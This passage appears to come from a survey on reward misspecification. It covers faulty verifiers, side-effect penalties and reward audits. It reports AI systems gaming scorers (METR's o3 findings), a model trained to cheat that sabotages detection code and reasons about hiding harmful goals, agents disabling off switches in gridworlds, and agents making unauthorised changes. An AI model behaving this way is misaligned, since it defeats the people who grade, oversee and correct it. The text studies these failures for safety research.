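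Egashira and colleagues also found that accepting errors on only one side of the correct answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides led only to a plateau, even though the error rate was strictly higher. A verifier's average accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to what training will do. Huang and others (2025), whom Egashira and colleagues cite, found that language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed answers, but were easier to exploit and led to worse models after training.

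These experiments used one kind of arithmetic and errors chosen to be easy to trigger. They show that systematically accepting wrong answers can ruin training, but they don't show how often the errors in real verifiers are this easy to find. Wrongful rejection isn't always the safer error. Arunkumar and colleagues report that another study added random errors to school mathematics problems and found wrongful rejection more damaging than wrongful acceptance.

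### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues worked out when training on a faulty verifier starts to make a model worse. They assume that the verifier stays the same during training and accepts every correct answer, so all its errors are wrongful acceptances. Each answer is then correct, an accepted error, or rejected. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is $p_G = p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

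$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. Correctness falls when the second term is larger than the first. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the share of accepted errors rises from 30% to 60%, for example, correctness falls from 35% to 32%. Someone watching only the reward would see steady progress.

To find when $q$ grows, they treat training as a smooth movement of the model's parameters in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each points in the direction that makes its kind of answer more likely. Let $d = \bar s_H - \bar s_G$ be the difference between the directions for accepted errors and for correct answers. Accepted errors then take up a rising share of the accepted answers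 exactly when

$$d^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert d\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they are. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. If it is negative, it counteracts the hack bias.

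In the simplest case, the model has a separately adjustable score for each of the three kinds of answer, and the expression reduces to $2q - 1$. The share of accepted errors then grows only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. Real models have no such safe range, because the same parameters affect every kind of answer. In a small simulated task, the share of accepted errors grew from a starting value of 30%, while correctness first rose and then fell. Correctness fell throughout the recorded period when accepted errors started at 50%, and rose when they started at 10%.

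Moya and colleagues then tested a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

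The hint and the starting mixture made the error very easy to find, so 2.2% is not an estimate for ordinary training. But the experiment shows that the effect persists despite the sampling noise and finite steps of real training, which the theory leaves out.

### What audits add

Neither the reward nor anything else recorded during training shows when the verifier has accepted a wrong answer. Even if a developer kept every prompt, answer, grade, parameter and gradient, the record would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, because the verifier would give the same grades. Moya and colleagues conclude that no monitor using only this record can tell a model that makes accepted errors from one that makes none, since it would raise alarms equally often for both.

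For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. This applies to penalties for moving away from the starting model. Laidlaw and colleagues derived a bound for such a penalty by assuming a known correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which the verifier can't supply.

The result applies only to someone who knows nothing about the task beyond the verifier's grades. A person who checks a few sums by hand has more information than that. Moya and colleagues call each such check an *audit*, which shows whether one accepted answer is correct.

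They use audits to add a correction to each training step. If $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the accepted errors that audits have found, the correction is

$$u = -\lambda\, P_\perp \nabla p_{H_A}.$$

The gradient $\nabla p_{H_A}$ points toward more of these errors, so the minus sign pushes the model away from them, with strength $\lambda$. $P_\perp$ removes the part of this push that would change how fast acceptance grows. Since total acceptance grows as before, any reduction in accepted errors becomes an equal gain in correct answers.

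If audits cover all accepted errors and the correction has some minimum effectiveness $\kappa$ throughout, the share of errors after time $t$ is at most

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right),$$

where $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure toward errors from the verifier. The first term dies away. The second remains for as long as the verifier keeps rewarding errors, but a stronger correction makes it smaller.

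In the digit task, the correction raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when audits covered every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they covered a random quarter. The second result is more useful, because a developer who can audit everything already has a perfect verifier. However, the task had only one main kind of error, and the audited quarter contained plenty of examples of it. The audits were also always right. A large coding project might have many rare errors, and experts could disagree about some of them.

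### A task with an exact true reward

Arunkumar and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict, before training, the damage a faulty verifier would cause. They needed a task in which a program could compute the true reward for every answer, so they chose access rules, which allow or block a software agent's action depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

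The model must explain a given decision. An exact program, the *oracle*, lists all the smallest sets of features that determine the decision regardless of the other features. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as $F_1$, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites. If three features determine a decision and the model cites those three and five others, precision is 0.375, recall is 1 and the reward is 0.55.

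They made seven faulty versions of this verifier. Before training, they measured two properties of each on test explanations of known quality. *Selection error* is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The *signed gap* is the verifier's average score minus the true reward. They call a verifier *optimistic* if the gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative. These terms cover all scores that are too high or too low, including those that wrongly accept or reject an answer.

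They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each verifier. Its true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two values, there were two runs:

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps that changed the model | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 93%, 84% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 |
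| Rewards recall and ignores precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.865 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows don't penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one late example, it cited eight features where three were enough, and the verifier gave it full marks. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

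The verifier that checked only the decision failed because almost every explanation contained the right decision, so all answers in a group earned the same reward and 137 of the 150 training steps changed nothing. The verifier that lacked a rule did no clear harm. Its scores were far too low, but it usually ranked explanations correctly, and training depends mostly on the ranking.

### What the audit predicted

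Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final reward under the exact verifier, 0.871, minus the final reward under the faulty one. Over 13 runs, it roughly followed

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the fraction of steps that changed the model. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first padding run in the table, the formula gives $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547 = 0.207$, and the observed damage was 0.204. For the verifier that checked only the decision, it gives 0.071, less than half the observed 0.158.

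Based on the slopes, an optimistic verifier did about 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one for the same selection error and fraction of effective steps. The proposed reason is that an optimistic verifier rewards a specific bad behaviour that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes part of the training signal.

This doesn't make pessimistic verifiers safe. Random misreading at 15% damaged the model about as much as padding did, because every step changed the model. Random errors had only a mild effect in the arithmetic experiments. One reason for the difference may be that a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features corrupts about 80% of explanations.

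Damage also combines improvement that the model missed with decline from its starting point. In the first padding run, missed improvement accounts for 0.140 of the 0.204 total and decline for 0.064. For the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly all the damage is missed improvement.

The slopes came from fitting the formula to finished runs, so the close match is not a successful prediction. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted padding before they trained on the second verifier in the table, but didn't timestamp the prediction. A stronger test came when they rewrote the program in another software framework and recorded their predictions before most of the new runs.

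The new runs reproduced the direction of the original results. The padding verifier did some damage in all ten, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. Optimistic verifiers again had the steeper slope, 0.565 compared with 0.175, but both slopes were less than a third of their original values. In the first set of new runs, the original slopes predicted damage of 0.311 from the padding verifier and 0.389 from the verifier that checked only the decision, but the observed damage was 0.084 and 0.033.

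Further runs ruled out three possible causes of this difference, all technical details of how the two programs stored or adjusted the model. The cause is still unknown. A developer can therefore use selection error and the signed gap to identify verifiers that look risky, but not to predict how much damage they will do.

The language-model verifier is a useful test of this approach. Its scores were too high at the start of training, so the researchers informally expected the model being trained to exploit it. The audit found that the verifier ranked explanations fairly well, and training on it did no measurable harm. These results come from only one run with one judge.

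Even an exact reward can be a poor measure outside the task it was written for. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained models on five real access policies, the model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature. This gave it one of the lowest precision scores but the highest $F_1$ score of the six models, though the differences in $F_1$ were within the margin of error.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

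The controlled experiments used small models and deliberately planted errors. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence from one of the most capable models of its time. METR, which measures what AI models can do, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks. In some runs, the model interfered with the scoring program or looked for the stored answer instead of solving the problem.

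The rate of reward hacking varied widely between tasks. METR found it in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a large set of tasks, but in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it occurred in all 21 runs. METR suggests that the model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

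These counts are probably too low. METR found suspicious runs by looking for unusually high scores or by having another model read the transcripts, and then checked them by hand. When it compared the two methods on runs of a different model, each missed cases that the other found. But METR also counted some runs in which the model searched for answers that weren't there, which not everyone would call cheating.

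A further question is whether o3 misunderstood the tasks. After one hacking attempt, METR asked the model ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its behaviour was acceptable. METR also added instructions to the task with the highest rate and ran each version 20 times:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
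|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help medical researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, 70% and 80% differ by only two runs, so the table shows no clear benefit from any of these instructions. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week project, found reward hacking in 10 of 10 runs on a training-optimisation task. Clearer instructions again didn't help, but a different instruction that described the situation reduced the number to 3 of 10. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but another language model judged the runs, and o3 showed signs of recognising that it was in a test and may have behaved better because of what it inferred about the test.

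o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's evaluation. METR thinks similar behaviour had earned reward during training and carried over to similar tasks. This explanation fits the experiments on faulty verifiers, but it is an inference, because METR could not observe o3's training. The rates also come from an early version of a 2025 model and can't be taken as the rates of current models. In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

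### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat in training might also change in ways unrelated to tests. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, selected because those ways of cheating worked in them.

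The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, tests showed that it also began to misbehave more in other ways, which the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful goals behind a friendly answer.

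Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Preventing the cheating stopped the wider misbehaviour, and so did more varied safety training. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, reduced the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. The reward was the same with and without the instruction, so it can't alone explain why cheating led to other misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions also learns other behaviour associated with rule-breaking in its training texts, and permission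 to cheat weakens that association.

The main objection is that the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and environments where cheating worked. The study therefore shows that cheating in realistic training can spread to other behaviour, but not how often this happens when a model has to discover the cheats itself. Inoculation prompting also leaves the faulty verifier in place, so the model doesn't learn to do the coding tasks properly.

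## Damage to things the reward does not mention

An agent can do its task exactly as intended and still damage something that the reward function leaves out. The usual test case is a grid in which a box blocks the way to a goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which reaching the goal adds 50 to the reward and each move subtracts 1. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, and the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still push it back.

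Suppose the short route takes five moves and the long one seven. Without discounting, their total rewards are 45 and 43, so a fully trained agent traps the box. Leaving the box out of the reward function gives it a weight of zero, as with the vase in the corridor, so the agent would trap ten boxes as readily as one.

The designer could add a penalty for trapped boxes, but the next room may contain a vase, a cable and a cat, each needing its own penalty of a suitable size. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) compare this to the *frame problem*, the problem in early AI research of how to specify everything an action does not change. They also point out that correcting the reward by hand does not address side effects that nobody foresaw.

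### Penalising deviation from a baseline

A general penalty replaces the list. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so large changes are more likely to be bad than good. The agent therefore receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, $d$ measures the deviation from it, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

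- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only.

The starting state is a poor baseline if the world changes by itself. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a person who eats it. Nobody can undo the meal, so an agent penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state has a reason to take the dish away. With either inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in both the baseline and the actual world, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal.

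The measures of deviation depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If the agent can't get there at all, the reachability is 0. The three measures are

$$d_{\text{UR}} = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t),$$

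$$d_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big),$$

$$d_{\text{AU}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{i}\big|V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|.$$

*Unreachability* (UR) measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. *Relative reachability* (RR) measures how much less reachable each state has become, averaged over all states $\mathcal S$. *Attainable utility* (AU) measures how much the best possible return has changed under each of a set $\mathcal R$ of other reward functions.

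Unreachability can't solve the box problem. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of it, so the exact starting state is gone on both routes. Suppose that trapping the box cuts off 80% of all states and pushing it aside cuts off 10%. The agent moves the box on its second step and, with $\gamma_r = 1$, pays for the change on that step and on every later one. At $\lambda = 2$, and leaving out the penalty on the final step, which is the same for both routes, the returns are:

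| Route | No penalty | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap the box, 5 moves | 45 | 39 | 40.2 |
| Push it aside, 7 moves | 43 | 33 | 42 |

With unreachability, the agent receives the full penalty for two more steps on the longer route, so a larger $\lambda$ favors trapping the box even more. With relative reachability, the longer route is better at any $\lambda$ above about 1.05.

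### One vase, two baselines

In another of these grids, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose $\lambda$ is 4, the agent removes the vase on step 3, and the vase would otherwise have broken on step 5. Let the deviation be 0.5 whenever the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other.

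Under the inaction baseline, the rescued vase differs from the broken one from step 5 to step 20. That costs 2 per step, or 32 in total. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, and it breaks on step 8, the worlds differ for only three steps:

| Behaviour | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue the vase and leave it | 18 | 48 |
| Rescue it, then put it back | 44 | 46 |
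| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent therefore undoes the benefit of its own task, a behavior researchers call *offsetting*. No positive $\lambda$ prevents this. A smaller $\lambda$ only narrows the gap, and when $\lambda$ is above about 33, the agent does nothing.

The stepwise baseline gives a single penalty of about 2 for rescuing the vase and about 2 more for putting it back, so leaving it safe is best. This requires a model of the future, because a vase that has just been put back on the belt is still whole, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing on the latest step would not have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen later if the agent did nothing more, a calculation called an *inaction rollout*. Without it, the first two behaviours would tie at 50.

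### Results for relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with every combination of baseline and measure. They scored behaviour with a hidden performance function, where 1 is the intended behaviour and 0 is the unwanted one, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Without a penalty, agents scored 0 in the box grid, 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase.

The unreachability measure scored 0 in the box grid with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using either of those two measures took the sushi. With the inaction baseline, agents using discounted relative reachability put the vase back. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems.

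Undiscounted relative reachability also worked with the ordinary inaction baseline. An agent with a whole vase can still reach every state that it could reach with a broken one, so it receives no penalty that it could offset. This holds only if the penalty counts decreases in reachability and ignores increases.

These results show how the best policies behave under each penalty, but not how easily a designer could obtain them. Krakovna and colleagues used the hidden performance function to choose $\lambda$ separately for each penalty and grid. They also gave each agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and computed reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid.

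### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, approached side effects through the designer's ability to correct a mistake. If a factory robot has a faulty reward function, its designers can rewrite it, but that won't help if the robot has already broken the machines. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalises each action for changing what the agent could achieve under other reward functions:

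$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i$ gives the optimal Q-values for the $i$-th auxiliary reward function. The auxiliary reward functions assign each state a random number between 0 and 1, so they contain no information about boxes or vases. The idea is that a trapped box lowers the best possible return under most reward functions, probably including the one the designer should have written. In the box grid, five random functions were enough.

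They tested variants of the method in five small grids. The table shows which unwanted behaviours remained:

| Agent | Traps the box | Bumps into a person | Disables its off switch | Puts the vase back | Blocks a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, inaction | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | no | no | no | no | no |
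| AUP, inaction | no | no | no | yes | no |
| AUP, starting state | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, decreases only | no | no | yes | no | no |
| AUP without a model of the environment | no | no | yes | no | no |

AUP penalises increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, because a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Shutdown removes that ability, so disabling the switch raises it compared with doing nothing.

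The agent without a model fails for another reason. It can disable the switch on either of its first two steps. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the switch determines whether the agent stays on at all. A rollout in which the agent takes no further action shows the full difference.

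Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized increases, so the table is not evidence that attainable utility is the better measure. The starting-state result for the off switch may also depend on the penalty weight, $\lambda$. Krakovna and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and found that agents with starting-state penalties left the switch alone. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 and report that behaviour only for weights above 1.

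### A larger test in SafeLife

Each of these grids has a few dozen states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, and a small disturbance can spread. The paper noted that reachability and attainable utility penalties needed further research before they could be used in this environment.

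Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect the reward. They trained a network to compress each observation into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward, because random rewards over billions of states would be too hard to learn from.

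They compared AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone, and with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value:

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | higher | similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |
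| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward |

In the first three tasks, nothing changes by itself, so the simple penalty closely matched the side-effect score and did well on side effects. In the last task, agents trained with it wandered erratically.

AUP has the advantage of penalizing changes only lightly if the agent can undo them. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can reach each other within $k$ steps, their values under any reward between 0 and 1 differ by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With the $\gamma = 0.97$ they used, a change that takes two steps to undo can alter a value by at most 1.97, while an irreversible one can alter it by up to 33.3. An agent can therefore move a crate out of the way with only a small penalty.

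The experiment shows that AUP can reduce side effects in a large environment, but not why. If the penalty works by sampling many possible goals, more auxiliary rewards should help, as they did in the small grids. But in SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also acted as a shaping reward, which would explain why some agents learned faster with it. They tested the agents in the same environments used for training.

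### How a penalty can cause harm

A penalty for changing the world can also stop the agent from doing its task. In the small AUP grids, entering the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn any auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the total reward is $1-\lambda$, so the agent never enters the goal when $\lambda > 1$. In SafeLife, agents became more cautious when the penalty's final weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights they stopped moving.

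Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that lowering the impact penalty's weight, $\lambda$, may not stop an agent from preferring inaction. In a chaotic environment, every ordinary movement eventually changes many things, such as the details of the weather. An agent that predicts these changes accurately is penalized for all of them, so better prediction makes inaction more attractive. Designers often start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but a single reduction can take the agent straight from doing nothing to causing damage.

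Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the agent could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled if the agent had done nothing and crashed. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define such a baseline for each kind of task.

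The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. Suppose one process releases 1 kg of poison and another releases 3 kg of oxygen for the same output. For any positive $\lambda$, the agent prefers the process that releases poison, unless the penalty is so high that it shuts the plant down. AUP could use auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value, but then the designer would again have to write down what matters.

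### Rewards for keeping future tasks possible

The stepwise baseline stops agents from undoing their work, but it also removes the incentive to repair damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

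Their 2020 method goes back to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, and derives the penalty from a simpler idea. Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent earns extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching a particular state. In a deterministic environment, this reward is

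$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta D \sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}.$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of steps needed to complete that task from the agent's state $s_T$ or from the baseline state $s'_T$. $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks, and $D$ is 1 at the end of an episode and $1-\gamma$ before that.

The maximum prevents the agent from interfering with other people. If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, a task that needs the sushi is impossible from the baseline state, so its term is zero whatever the agent does, and the agent gains nothing by taking the dish away. But if the agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole, it loses the terms for every task that needs the vase. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy,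 and that the reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

They compared the method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of unwanted behaviours per episode:

| Extra reward | Takes sushi | Breaks vase | Traps box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
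| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded for returning to the starting state loses that reward as soon as it does its task, and then has no incentive to spare the boxes. The exact future-task method spares every box, but it ran out of memory on a grid with three. The neural network handled that grid and prevented about two thirds of the damage.

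Because this baseline starts at the beginning of the episode, the agent may again put the rescued vase back on the belt. According to Lindner and colleagues, the proposed remedy is to reward every state in which the task is complete. In the worked example, a reward of more than 2 for each step with the vase off the belt would be enough. They object that such a reward may lead the agent to accept other damage to stay in those states, that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. They suggest instead working out which changes are consequences of the task and letting the agent reverse only the others.

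### Side effects in language-model agents

All these methods need to compare states of the world, and most need to know what would have happened without the agent. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that such penalties are limited to fairly simple environments like gridworlds, because advanced agents operate in environments that nobody can observe completely. Recent work on language-model agents has mostly measured side effects rather than trained agents to avoid them.

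*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An agent asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series might cancel the whole series. For each task, a program compares the agent's changes with a list of permitted ones. This list can be short because it covers only what a single request allows, which avoids the endless job of listing everything to protect. However, someone has to write a new list for every task.

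Agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful runs. The second figure is partly a result of the scoring, because tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first, had no goal that it could fail. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. An agent's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

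The benchmark records whether a change was permitted, not how much harm it did. Counting only changes visible outside the workspace lowers the overall rate to 7.6%. As in the gridworlds, caution also had a drawback. Requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers coding agents that complete a harmless request but also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls. It calls this "harmful success" and warns that users may not notice the damage because the task looks finished. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests something close to the weight $\lambda$ by showing a model an animal in its path and what the model would give up to avoid it. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

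Reversibility has carried over more directly, though as a rule for judging or blocking actions. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a language model grades the behaviour of agents that operate computers, and its instructions class risky but reversible actions as medium. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard program that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. It also describes labels that developers can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive, though these are only advisory.

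*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest successor to AUP. It keeps the comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the Q-values with scores from separate evaluators. The method chooses among actions that a trained agent proposes and leaves the agent's training reward unchanged. These studies did not test whether a penalty during training would make language-model agents more careful.

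## Checking a reward function before training

A *reward audit* checks a reward function, or behaviour trained on it, for unintended side effects. It can begin before any agent exists. The simplest checks need only the reward formula and some arithmetic. Others need a model of the environment, a second reward function for comparison, or the program that computes the reward.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

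Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, drew up eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on training self-driving cars. They studied ten of these papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing information. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

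| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | Clear shaping in 13 of 19 papers; 8 of these were among the ten, and none of the 8 discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | Two drives that the reward ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 reward functions preferred a crash to staying parked |
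| Risk tolerance | A higher chance of failure than people would accept | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits of a trained agent that raise its return | One mild case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward ignores | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
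| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that help an agent learn | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount factor, step length or end of the episode | 9 of 10 papers |

The first check follows textbook advice to reward the outcome and let the agent work out how to achieve it. The reward function in one of the papers instead subtracts 0.01 for every lane change, although changing lanes may be the safest response to an erratic driver. The fourth check needs a trained agent, but the others can all be done before training.

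### Crashing or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two drives that people would have no trouble ranking. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Here are the returns for five of the nine reward functions, without discounting:

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
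|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, a camera-based driving system (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout driving (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
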